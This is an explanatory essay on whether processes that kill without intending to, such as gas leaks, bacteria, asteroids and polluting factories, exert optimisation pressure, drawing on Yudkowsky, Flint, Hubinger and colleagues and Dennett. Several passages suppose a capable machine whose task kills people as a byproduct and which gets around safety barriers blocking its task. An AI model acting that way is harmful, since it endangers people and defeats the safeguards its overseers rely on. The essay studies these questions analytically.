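# Byproduct or Optimised Outcome: Whether Processes That Kill Incidentally Count as Optimisation Pressure

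## The question and the cases it turns on

Optimisation pressure is a persistent influence that moves a system towards outcomes that rank higher by some standard. A breeder who keeps only the hens that lay the most eggs exerts it on the flock. But much of what kills people, including gas explosions, infections and falls, does so without anyone choosing the victims. The question is whether such processes still exert a kind of optimisation pressure, or whether the deaths are only byproducts of things that happen for other reasons or for none. The answer affects who is to blame for a death, how to prevent accidents and disease, and how to judge the safety of powerful machines.

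### Volition and the causes of death

Thane Ruthenis's forum post *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* compares superintelligent AI to a planet-destroying beam weapon and argues that such an AI would kill everyone by accident unless its makers aimed it exactly. One commenter objected that an artificial general intelligence (a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind) would be "incomparably safer" if it lacked volition, a will of its own. Its makers could move slowly, build in breakpoints and study modelled outputs first. The commenter allowed that the machine would still be dangerous in the way that many powerful technologies are, but thought it very unlikely to drive humanity extinct.

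Another commenter answered with mortality statistics. In every year from 1990 to 2019, suicide accounted for less than 2% of deaths worldwide and homicide for less than 1%. Conflict and terrorism together stayed below 1% in every year but one. Alcohol and drug disorders, which might count as volitional, added little. The commenter concluded that at least 97% of deaths happen without anyone's volition, and that this gave no reason to think leaving volition out of a system would make it safe.

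Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally* (2021) is consistent with the estimate. For 2019, the last year in the commenter's range, it gives 760,000 suicides, 415,000 homicides and 63,000 deaths from conflict and terrorism. Together they make up 1.238 million of about 55 million deaths, or 2.3%. Diarrhoeal diseases alone killed more people, 1.53 million.

The latest figures, for 2023, come from the Global Burden of Disease study, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's recurring estimate of death and illness in every country. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* uses them to report that 60.0 million people died that year, 1.3% by suicide and less than 1% through homicide, battle and other violence between people. Heart diseases caused 32% of deaths, cancers 18%, infections about 14% and accidents about 4%. More than 97% of deaths fall outside the categories of intended death.

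The figures for war are among the less certain. The GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators note in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) that reports of deaths in conflicts and natural disasters tend to arrive late. War deaths are also spread very unevenly, so the 97%, which is a global average, is far from accurate in some places. In Palestine in 2023, conflict and terrorism killed about 386 people per 100,000 after adjusting for age, nearly four times the worldwide rate for ischaemic heart disease, the world's leading cause of death.

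Deaths are harder to classify when human choices contribute to them but aren't aimed at killing anyone. Researchers assign each death a single underlying cause, so a smoker's death from lung cancer is recorded as cancer, not smoking. They estimate the effect of risk factors such as smoking separately. They work out how much a factor raises mortality above a theoretical minimum (a world in which nobody smokes, for example) and how many people it affects, then calculate how many deaths its absence would have prevented. Using 2019 data, Our World in Data reports that smoking and air pollution each account for millions of deaths a year.

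*Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, an older study of many such factors, attributed 61.0% of all deaths in 2017 to the behavioural, environmental, occupational and metabolic risks it covered. Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025) have since published estimates for a longer list in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. The 61% includes deaths attributed to metabolic risks such as high blood pressure, which nobody decides to have, so it isn't the share of deaths that people bring about by choice. Adding up the deaths attributed to factors that do involve choices wouldn't give that share either, because one death can fall under several factors and, as Our World in Data's *Data update* points out, the sum can exceed the number of people who died.

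Road crashes raise a similar difficulty. Epidemiologists class them as accidents, but each driver chose to drive, and some chose to speed or drink beforehand.

How much this matters depends on what the volition has to be about. If someone must intend the death, then deaths from smoking, air pollution and traffic collisions all belong with the 97%, and the commenter's figure stands. If it is enough that someone's choice helped cause the death, the figure is much lower, though we can't tell from the risk-factor estimates how much lower. Air pollution will come up again because people deliberately run the engines and furnaces that cause it, but hardly any of them want the deaths.

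The commenter's figure shows that a lack of intentions doesn't make something safe, because most of what kills people has none. But it doesn't show whether intention, or steering of any kind, adds danger. A cause's share of deaths depends on how many people it reaches as well as how dangerous it is to them, and everyone has a heart that can fail, while few people have an enemy who wants them dead.

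Suppose that 100 people die in a year in a town of 10,000, 97 of them from illness and accidents and three killed by a poisoner who tried to kill four. Deliberate killing accounts for only 3% of the deaths, but the people the poisoner picked had a 75% risk of dying, compared with about 1% for an ordinary resident. Murders in real towns are also rare partly because people maintain laws, locks and police to prevent them.

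The objection about safer machines was a conditional claim of this kind. It compared a machine that has volition with one that doesn't, and mortality tables contain no such comparison. They contain even less evidence about extinction, because every death they record happened in a world where humanity survived.

Participants in the exchange also disagreed about what "volition" means. A third participant replied that a machine acquires it as soon as someone gives it a command, in the sense that it is then optimising some output that affects the world. The commenter with the statistics doubted that the term has a clear meaning for artificial systems, since nobody has a model detailed enough to say which of them have volition. "Optimisation" is the better word because it doesn't require a mind, so we can ask whether a bacterium or a machine is optimising without first deciding what it wants.

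### Byproducts and optimised outcomes

Dovetail's *Optimization* briefly describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, the set of all conditions a system could be in. Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. The example of the breeder and the hens shows how the related terms fit together.

A breeder who keeps the best-laying hens in each generation moves the flock towards heavy laying. Heavy laying is the target, which is the outcome, or set of outcomes, towards which a process moves a system. The extra eggs are an optimised outcome because they occur as a result of the breeder selecting for them. If the best layers happen to have weak bones, the flock's bones also weaken over the generations, although the breeder never chose a hen for her bones. This weakness is a byproduct, an effect that a process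 produces without selecting for it or steering towards it. It is also a side effect of optimisation, because the process that produced it was steering towards something else.

Some byproducts have no optimisation behind them, as when lightning splits a tree. Knowing about a byproduct does not make it an optimised outcome. A breeder who notices that the animals have weak bones and carries on as before has still not selected for weak bones, though an onlooker might think worse of the breeder.

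These are working definitions in plain words. *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition of an optimising system is currently accepted in the sense that agent foundations requires, even though people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. Part of the difficulty is that an observer can always declare, after the event, that whatever a system did was what it was optimising for, much as any series of choices maximises some preference. An observer who looked only at the casualties could describe an accidental explosion as a process aimed at exactly those people.

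Simple objects such as bottle caps are also difficult cases. A cap keeps in water that might otherwise spill and end up anywhere. This greatly narrows the range of possible futures, but few people would call the cap an optimiser.

Dovetail also contrasts agents, which are "trying" to bring about changes, with a ball that rolls into a valley. The ball ends up in a predictable place from many starting points, and *Defining optimization* counts such systems as optimisers, though dull ones. On this view, a process can optimise without a mind. It does not follow that every process that reliably causes deaths is optimising for them, and most of the disagreement is about that further step.

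### Seven cases

The following cases differ in what, if anything, the process behind the deaths is steering towards.

- An accidental explosion: gas leaks into a block of flats, a spark ignites it, and the blast kills the residents.
- A bomber: a person plants a bomb in a similar block of flats in order to kill the people who live there.
- Tetanus: a soil bacterium enters a wound and produces a toxin that can kill the patient, who does not pass the infection on to anyone else.
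- Anthrax: a bacterium kills grazing animals and spreads largely by way of spores from their carcasses, so that the death of the host appears to help it reach the next one.
- An asteroid: a large body on a collision course with Earth kills people on a path that gravity has fixed.
- A polluting factory: a company makes goods for profit, and the fumes from its chimneys shorten the lives of people downwind.
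- A machine pursuing an unrelated goal: a capable machine carries out a task that has nothing to do with people, and kills them because of what the task uses up or sets loose.

The bomber and the gas leak may cause the same blast and the same number of deaths, so any difference between them must come from something other than the physical harm. Tetanus and anthrax allow a comparison where no mind is involved, and they differ in whether natural selection could have favoured the killing itself. The factory steers towards producing goods and the machine towards finishing a task, and both cause deaths as a byproduct. The asteroid involves no living thing, selection or plan, so it is the clearest candidate for a killer that optimises nothing, provided that falling under gravity does not itself count as optimisation.

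### Three separate questions

The bomber makes it easy to run together three questions that have different answers elsewhere:

- Is the death optimised for?
- Is it morally different from a death that nobody aimed at?
- Does it call for different precautions?

For the bomber, the answer to all three questions is plausibly yes. He steers towards the deaths, he wrongs his victims in a way that a gas leak cannot, and he may carry the bomb around a barrier if the building's owner installs one.

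Whether a process optimises for deaths is a separate question from whether anyone has done wrong. If selection has favoured anthrax strains that kill their hosts, the deaths are optimised for in at least one sense, but nobody has done anything wrong. The factory's managers do not steer towards anyone's death. Yet if they know about the fumes and could afford filters, many people would hold them responsible, and some would judge them almost as harshly as if they had meant the harm.

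Answering either of these questions is not enough to decide what precautions to take. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic whether or not killing the patient helps them spread, so doctors may have to plan for a changing threat even where death is a byproduct and no one is to blame. Likewise, the designers of the machine with an unrelated goal may be right that it is not steering towards anybody's death. But if it is good at getting around whatever obstructs its task, it may also get around a safety barrier that is in the way.

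## Judging optimisation by results and by response to disturbance

The working definitions don't include a way to check whether a gas leak or a bacterium optimises for deaths. One way is to work out how unlikely a result at least as extreme would have been by chance. Another is to disturb the process and see whether the same result still occurs. The two methods can give different answers for the same explosion.

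### Scoring an outcome in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, takes the first approach in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts from a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline measure, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation takes place. If the possible outcomes are finite in number and equally likely, the baseline can be a simple count.

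To score an outcome, add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high, including the outcome itself, and call the total p. The optimisation power, in bits, is then:

log₂(1/p)

Each halving of p adds one bit, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable when p is very small. Yudkowsky points out that randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

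The ordering doesn't have to match what anyone wants, so we can rank explosions by how many people they kill. Suppose a gas explosion of a fixed size is equally likely at any of 1,024 sites in a town, and would kill a different number of people at each. If it happens at the deadliest site, only one site in 1,024 ranks at least as high, so the score is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. At the median site, half of all sites rank at least as high, so the score is 1 bit. At the least deadly site, every site ranks at least as high, so the score is zero.

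Accidents also score on this measure. If the site is random, the average score is about 1.44 bits, and one accident in 1,024 scores the full 10. A high score therefore doesn't prove that anything selected the site, though Yudkowsky regards highly optimised events as strong evidence of an optimisation process.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the optimiser would have done. Suppose a bomber always picks the deadliest site. An explosion he causes is 1,024 times as likely to be there as one caused by a leak. But if leaks cause explosions 10,000 times as often as such bombers do, a leak is still nearly ten times as likely to be the cause. An explosion at the second-deadliest site would score 9 bits, but this bomber can't have caused it because he would never have chosen that site.

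A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this objection in general form. To judge whether an optimiser was at work, we should compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without one, rather than measure the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. If we knew that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits would be evidence that none was present.

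Choosing the target after the event is a problem here too, because any explosion gets 10 bits if we rank its site first. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence and someone suggests that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answers that the supposed preferences must shorten the total description of what happens. Naming one site out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a ranking invented for a single explosion takes as much information to describe as it saves. The ranking "deadliest first" has a short description and we can choose it in advance, so it would save a lot of information if repeated explosions happened at sites near the top of the list.

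### The choice of baseline

So far the example has assumed an explosion and varied only its location, but the residents were harmed because there was an explosion at all. Suppose instead that the baseline is an ordinary night, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of an explosion somewhere in the town. All sites are still equally likely, and an explosion at any of them would kill at least one person.

| Outcome | p, given that an explosion occurs | Score | p, for an ordinary night | Score |
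|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at the deadliest site | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Explosion at the median site | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2,048 | 11 bits |
| Explosion at the least deadly site | 1 | 0 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| No explosion | not applicable | not applicable | 1 | 0 bits |

Every explosion gains 10 bits, even one at the least deadly site, because the extra bits reflect only how rare explosions are. If we treat "no explosion" as certain under the baseline, p is zero for any explosion and the score has no finite value. A leaking pipe would then absurdly appear to have unlimited optimisation power.

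The arithmetic is sound in each case, so we have to choose between the baselines on other grounds. Yudkowsky's baseline is supposed to describe a world without optimisation. Whether that world contains gas explosions depends on whether a gas explosion is itself optimisation, which is what we hoped to learn from the score. The bomber raises the same problem in a milder form. We might set his baseline by imagining that he leaves his bomb at a random site, but then we have already identified him as the part of the world whose influence we need to remove.

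Another commenter complained that the score depends mostly on the size of the problem space. If we divide each building in the town into two equally likely sites, the deadliest of the 2,048 scores 11 bits, although the blast is unchanged. The score also leaves out effort, so a bomber who finds the deadliest site after months of inspection scores the same as one who picks it on his first guess. Yudkowsky accepts that optimisation power can't be calculated exactly for most real problems, and offers the measure as a standard against which to compare rougher judgements.

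His essay also contains a remark that leads towards the second approach. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description. Talking about optimisation becomes useful when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but still predict a narrow final outcome.

### Reaching the same target after a disturbance

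Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) builds a definition around the response to disturbance. An optimising system tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards the same target when disturbed on the way. Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system, including any person or machine that may be doing the optimising, so we don't have to find the optimiser first.

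One of his examples is a computer finding the square root of two. The program starts from a guess, such as 1.0, and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller, which is zero when x² is exactly 2. If someone overwrites the guess with another positive number while the program is running, the next few adjustments still bring it to about 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such tampering. The basin doesn't include negative guesses, because small adjustments from those would lead to about −1.414, which also makes the expression zero.

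A team of builders with a blueprint and a stock of materials is another optimising system. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. The system's basin of attraction also has limits, since an accident that killed the builders or destroyed the materials would leave the house unfinished.

Flint compares optimising systems along three dimensions:

- Robustness: how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
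- Duality: how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on.
- Retargetability: whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as capable of reaching one.

A ball rolling into a valley is only slightly robust to disturbance. It still reaches the bottom if someone pushes it sideways, but a fence across the slope will stop it, and it wouldn't roll at all if it were a cube. We also generally couldn't make it settle somewhere else by changing it microscopically.

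Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the system recover from disturbances that gravity alone could not overcome, because the robot can lift the ball over the fence. The system also has duality, since the robot does the optimising and the ball is what it acts on. It is also retargetable, since reversing one sign in the robot's code could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point it can find.

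The robot also has new weaknesses. An error in a single bit of memory may disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A tree is less vulnerable in this way because it has no separate engine, no one part we can point to that optimises the rest. It grows towards its full size after losing branches, and may even regrow from a stump. Flint concludes from such comparisons that optimisation is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between systems that optimise and those that don't.

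Flint's example of a system that fails the test is a billiard table with the balls in motion. Moving one ball changes the later collisions, and the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. Nothing brings them back to the arrangement they would otherwise have reached, so Flint concludes that the table is not an optimising system. This is right about the balls' positions, but their speeds do have a dependable end state, because friction brings every ball to a stop however often we interfere.

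Flint does not count the universe as a whole as an optimising system, or at most calls it an extremely weak one, even though it might seem to be the most robust of all. By the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system tends towards maximum entropy, a state of complete disorder in which matter and energy are spread almost evenly, and it does so from practically any starting point. But nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder. The target therefore takes up almost the entire basin of attraction, and reaching it rules out very few arrangements.

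### What a gas explosion moves towards

Natural gas is mostly methane. When methane burns, each molecule combines with two molecules of oxygen to produce carbon dioxide and water:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

The products contain less chemical energy than the methane and oxygen did, and the difference is released as heat. Methane can still mix with air for hours without burning, because the molecules need some energy to start reacting. A spark gives a few molecules that energy, the heat from their reaction ignites the gas around them, and the flame spreads through the room. The hot gases push outwards until the windows and walls give way. The reaction runs towards chemical equilibrium, the state in which the mixture has no further net change. Burning methane reaches it when almost all the methane or almost all the oxygen has been used up.

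The explosion resembles the ball in the valley if we consider only the amount of unburnt gas. The gas burns whether the spark comes from a boiler or a light switch, and wherever the furniture stands. This basin of attraction also has edges. Methane burns in air only if it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the mixture, so opening the windows early enough can prevent the explosion.

The number of deaths doesn't behave like this. Suppose 40 people live in the building, and the smell of gas drives them out to the car park ten minutes before the explosion. The gas burns much as it would have with everyone indoors, and nobody dies. The blast doesn't shift towards the car park or grow larger to compensate. If the residents had instead gathered in the room above the leak, more of them would have died, but the chemistry would have been the same.

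If a bomber who wants to kill the same 40 people sees them leave, he can wait until they return or carry the bomb to the car park. If the front door is locked, he can try the back. This is tracking, which means changing course when circumstances change so that the same outcome still comes about. Tracking makes the deaths likely across many arrangements of people and doors.

The bomber also gives the system duality, because the police can arrest him without changing the building or its residents. He gives it something close to retargetability too, because a short message with a different address might send him to another street, while no message could redirect a gas leak.

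The bomber's tracking ends when the bomb goes off. From then on, where people are standing doesn't affect how the explosive reacts, just as it doesn't affect how the methane reacts. So the bomb by itself doesn't steer towards deaths any more than the leak does. The bomber and his bomb together form a system that does, until detonation.

A process can therefore optimise for one variable without optimising for the deaths it directly causes. Under the broad form of Flint's definition, the gas explosion may qualify as optimising for burnt gas. The deaths are still a byproduct, because they depend on where people are, and nothing in the process restores the death toll if people move away. This conclusion holds even if we don't call burning an optimisation process.

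Testing the response to disturbance also separates two cases that the score in bits could not. An accidental gas explosion at the deadliest of the 1,024 sites gets 10 bits, and so does a bomb planted there. If we moved the residents beforehand, the gas leak would stay where it was, but the bomber might choose another site. We can't rerun a fatal explosion with the residents elsewhere, so we have to rely on what we know about burning gas and about bombers, or compare many explosions under different conditions.

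A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* gave further examples of processes with a target other than death. The reviewer argued that, without some additional requirement, a study of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimises for higher temperatures. It would also include the collapse of a false vacuum, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of lower-energy space forms and keeps expanding. The reviewer objected that these risks and the risks posed by AI need very different solutions.

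The reviewer thinks they lack learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome across a class of possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. For example, a bomber who doesn't know which flats are occupied can find out by watching the lights. Requiring learning is stricter than requiring tracking alone, since a simple thermostat tracks a temperature without learning anything about the house.

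### Death as a very large target

Killing is hard to count as optimisation under a definition that requires a small target. There are far more ways to arrange the atoms of a human body into something dead than into something alive. If we compare dead states with all possible arrangements, a process that kills people moves them from a tiny region into an enormous one, which looks like the universe drifting into disorder.

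In Flint's framework, an optimising system dies when something pushes it out of its basin of attraction, so that it no longer returns to its target. An existential catastrophe would be the same event on the scale of all life on Earth. On this view, a body's death is the failure of one optimising system, whether or not another system was optimising for it.

We have good reason not to infer optimisation from people reliably dying. Everyone who now lives in the block of flats will be dead in 150 years, whatever happens to the gas pipes. If we waited long enough, a process could therefore appear to have killed them all with perfect robustness.

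But the large-target objection can't be the whole answer, because the number of dead arrangements would rule out optimisation by the bomber too. We have to compare the deaths with what would normally happen to the residents in the time he has. On almost any night, all 40 would survive, so 40 deaths are a narrow target, and he can steer towards it. One of Flint's suggested refinements, judging a system only up to a stated time, helps here because it excludes the deaths from old age that would eventually happen without him.

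Yudkowsky's measure has the same feature. If the baseline gives equal weight to every arrangement of the residents' atoms, their deaths score almost no bits. If it reflects the ordinary risks of a night at home, they score many bits, whether a leak or a bomber caused them. We can use the size of the target to judge how unusual the deaths are, but we need to know about tracking to judge whether the process was directed at them.

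Death can also be a very small target if the description leaves out enough detail. In Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step. A 10 by 10 board has 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, and only one of them is empty. Boards with a few isolated live cells all become empty in a single step, so the empty board looks like a target with a basin of configurations that lead to it. Calling this optimisation would be too permissive, because almost any stable pattern would also qualify. Isolated cells far enough from the pattern die too and leave it unchanged.

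### How the description changes the answer

The Game of Life example is an instance of the wider objection that the result depends on how we choose the state space. A commenter on *The ground of optimization* proposed adding any number of dummy variables to a system's description and supposing that the system sets them all to zero at every step. The basin of attraction can then be as large as we like while the target stays the same size. For example, a program that keeps setting an 8-bit variable to zero reduces 256 possibilities to one. With a 64-bit variable, it reduces more than 18 billion billion possibilities to one, though the task is no harder. The commenter suggested using the simplest adequate description, but doubted that this would make observers with different starting assumptions agree.

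The boundary of the system also matters. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because after a push it enters a new orbit instead of returning to the old one. One reader replied that a satellite is much like a ball in a valley if the target is "wreckage on the Earth's surface", since drag gradually brings it down from many orbits. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its path, the target can be the chosen orbit, and drag becomes a disturbance.

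We face a similar choice with the block of flats. The system steers towards fewer deaths if we include a fire brigade that searches the building and revives casualties, but not if we leave the brigade out. With the brigade included, the explosion is one of the disturbances the system has to overcome. The answer isn't arbitrary, but the question "does it optimise?" is incomplete until someone specifies the system and the variable.

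Another objection is that the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, so if we count every arrangement of every atom, the system can't move from a large set of possibilities into a smaller one. The critic gave the example of a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed container of soil and air. The mushroom looks more orderly than what it grew from, but the container as a whole becomes more disordered.

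This affects even the ball in the valley, which comes to rest by giving up its energy as heat. The heat spreads among the molecules of the ground and increases the number of ways they can be arranged. The target is small when we count only the positions of the ball. Flint discusses a related worry, that every system eventually runs down, and proposes either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit, but neither proposal determines which variables to count.

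Yudkowsky's essay offers a more helpful example. Suppose the fate of the world depends on a switch whose position nobody knows. Someone who forces it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but must add at least that much entropy elsewhere, perhaps by releasing a photon of waste heat. Although total entropy has not fallen, the change counts as an improvement because people care about the switch, not the photon.

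By the same reasoning, we can treat burnt gas as a small target even though the explosion produces plenty of disorder, because we are tracking only the amount of methane left and ignoring the exact motion of the molecules. The reasoning also shows that even if the gas always burns, we need a separate argument about deaths to conclude that the process was bound to kill.

### Black holes and one-shot solvers

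Flint's definition may also include too much. A commenter asked whether putting a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy would turn the galaxy into a system that optimises for a larger black hole. Flint accepted that it would. He added that a large planet placed near several smaller ones would also qualify, if gravity eventually brought them together. But he wrote that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles, and he took the case to show that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

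This answer is reasonable as long as "optimising system" remains a broad label. A black hole swallows matter that comes close enough from many directions, but it does not adjust to catch matter that passes at a safe distance. It would kill the crew of a spacecraft that fell in, but their deaths would be no more of a target than those in the gas explosion. The label becomes misleading if someone takes it to mean that a black hole will find a way around whatever people do to avoid it.

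The same commenter pointed out that some goals have no target state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever their current speed. A bomber who wants as many deaths as possible has the same sort of goal. The commenter proposed replacing the target with a ranking of states and defining an optimising system as one that keeps moving up the ranking.

Flint was wary of this change because he thought every system would qualify if rankings could be invented after the event. He wanted the definition to pick out systems that "get back on track" after a push. The commenter doubted that every system would qualify, and imagined a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If the rock is moved outside the box, nothing further happens, so it doesn't move towards higher-ranked states under any ranking, except trivially when all states are ranked equal. Flint agreed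 about the rock. In any case, tracking can be adapted to a ranking. For example, if the residents spread out over several buildings, we can see whether the bomber changes his plan in order to kill more of them.

The definition may also exclude too much. Some programs solve an optimisation problem directly, without making a guess and improving it. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2(x − 3), equal to zero and return x = 3. A commenter objected that this is plainly optimisation. A method that tries many options at once and selects the best also has no single starting guess to improve.

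Flint asked why a dependence on time should count against his definition. The commenter replied that the mathematical problem of finding the x that gives the best value of a function doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if any definition of optimisation required it. Another participant suggested treating the initial state of the computer as the starting point, since the program still takes time to run. That provides a path from start to finish but not much robustness, because the program will return the wrong answer if someone changes a number halfway through the algebra.

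The program does respond to earlier changes. If we give it (x − 7)² instead, it returns 7. Similarly, a bomber might study a map of the town, pick the site where most people live, leave a bomb with a timer and fly abroad. If the residents moved out the next day, he would do nothing. If they had moved before he looked at the map, he would have picked a different site, whereas a leaking pipe would have been in the same place either way. To find out whether a process tracks deaths, we therefore have to consider what would have happened if people had been somewhere else before the site was settled, as well as what happens when they move afterwards.

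## Judging optimisation by internal search or by prediction

We could instead imagine removing the process rather than moving the residents. On this removal test, a system optimises for an outcome if there is much more of that outcome than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Every cause of death passes this test. Without the gas leak, 40 people would have lived, so the leak would count as optimising for their deaths, as would a patch of ice on which someone slips and dies.

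### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gives two counterexamples to the removal test: a bottle cap and his own liver. The cap passes the test for keeping water in, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed for that purpose. Filan couldn't stay alive or earn money without his liver, so the test implies that his liver is optimising his bank balance. He added the liver partly because we might dismiss the cap on the grounds that "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than "optimiser", whereas a liver has no such simple description.

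*The ground of optimization* contains an answer to each example. The water in a capped bottle starts inside and stays inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin of attraction. A drop placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. One reader of Filan's examples imagined a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing equipment that people could not remove. That cap would be an optimiser, because it would stay on in circumstances where an ordinary cap would come off.

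Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. A person who wants money can get around many obstacles, so the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a part that the system can't do without. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising is a mistake, like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

But we do sometimes need to single out a part. Without the bomber's liver, the 40 residents would have lived. If they had moved to the car park, the bomber would have changed his plan, but his liver would have worked as before. So we can say the liver was necessary for the deaths without saying it was directed at them.

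The removal test can also miss real optimisers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised cases against the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. She doesn't know that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have avoided shooting him.

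Filan adapts the idea in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he clearly isn't optimising to lose. Filan thinks that Flint's definition gives the right result here, at least if his opponent is weaker than he is. A similar case is a bomber whose accomplice would otherwise have planted the same bomb in the same place. Removing the bomber would save nobody, but the deaths are still his target.

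A commenter was not sure that the Go example succeeds. If Filan only wanted his side to win, he should have let Shin play, so perhaps he was optimising for winning by himself. But Filan doesn't know Shin is there, as the commenter recognised, and we have to take his beliefs into account.

The commenter gave an example of a woman who has spent her life in a room with one button. People have given her every reason to think that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. If we looked only at the results, we would conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. Similarly, a nurse who gives patients poison from a mislabelled bottle may kill them all while trying to cure them. To see what either of them is steering towards, we need to know how she chose what to do.

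### Searching for the best option

Filan suggested that a good definition would refer to a system's internal workings, so that we could recognise an optimiser without having to run it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) propose such a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They argue that the bottle cap is not an optimiser because it runs no search. Its designer optimised it by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle.

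Explosions fail this test too. Burning methane doesn't compare different ways of burning, and nothing in it represents a number of deaths. Nothing in it represents an amount of burnt gas either, so the explosion isn't an optimiser even in the broad sense that Flint's definition may allow. The bomber who picks a site from a map, sets a timer and flies abroad passes, because he compared the sites by how many people he would kill. He passes even though he can no longer respond if those people move.

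The definition also leaves out some things that track a target. A simple heat-seeking missile turns towards the hottest object in view and follows an aircraft that swerves. It can do this without comparing plans or representing the pilot's death. A missile that works this way is, like the bottle cap, a product of its designers' search. The pilot still has to treat it as something that will follow the aircraft. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

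One reason to look inside a system is that different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and we couldn't tell which until we put it in a maze with blue doors. Similarly, if a bomber has only attacked occupied buildings, we can't tell from his record alone whether he aims to kill the people or destroy the buildings.

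Natural selection is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimiser whose objective is roughly genetic fitness, though they say this is only an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Mutation and reproduction resemble a search, since mutations produce variants and those that leave more descendants become more common. But the objective isn't represented anywhere. Nothing in nature records fitness and consults the record, the way a poultry breeder can write down how many eggs each hen lays and check the figures before deciding which hens to keep.

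On a strict reading, natural selection isn't an optimiser, and a single bacterium isn't one either if it only follows chemical responses that selection has shaped. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of plants, which aren't "trying" to achieve anything.

We could drop the requirement of a represented objective, but then we would need another way to exclude trivial cases. A stream that washes away light pebbles and leaves heavy ones also starts with variety and keeps some of it by a standard. But pebbles don't reproduce, so heavy ones don't give rise to heavier ones, whereas a microbe can pass on an advantageous mutation to descendants that can acquire others. This ability to accumulate improvements matters to anyone trying to control a disease. It doesn't depend on a represented objective, so the search definition misses some killers that can get better at what they do.

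Looking inside a system may not reveal its objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks to sort points into two groups. Each network learned one of two versions of the task. They then trained another program to work out from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which version it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They concluded that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because many different arrangements can carry out the same task, though they accept that the kind of program they used may explain the failure. These networks didn't search by comparing plans, so the result doesn't show that an objective would be undetectable in a system that does.

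Researchers have had more success with activations, the values that pass through a network as it runs. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained some versions of a language model on feedback from a few words of a text and others on feedback from every word. A classifier could then distinguish the versions by their activations, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This counts as detecting goals only if sparse feedback produces more goal-directed systems, as they assume.

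### Predicting behaviour from a goal

We can also leave a system closed and ask which description best predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies:

- The physical stance: predict from physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the heat.
- The design stance: assume that the thing will work as designed. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.
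- The intentional stance: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

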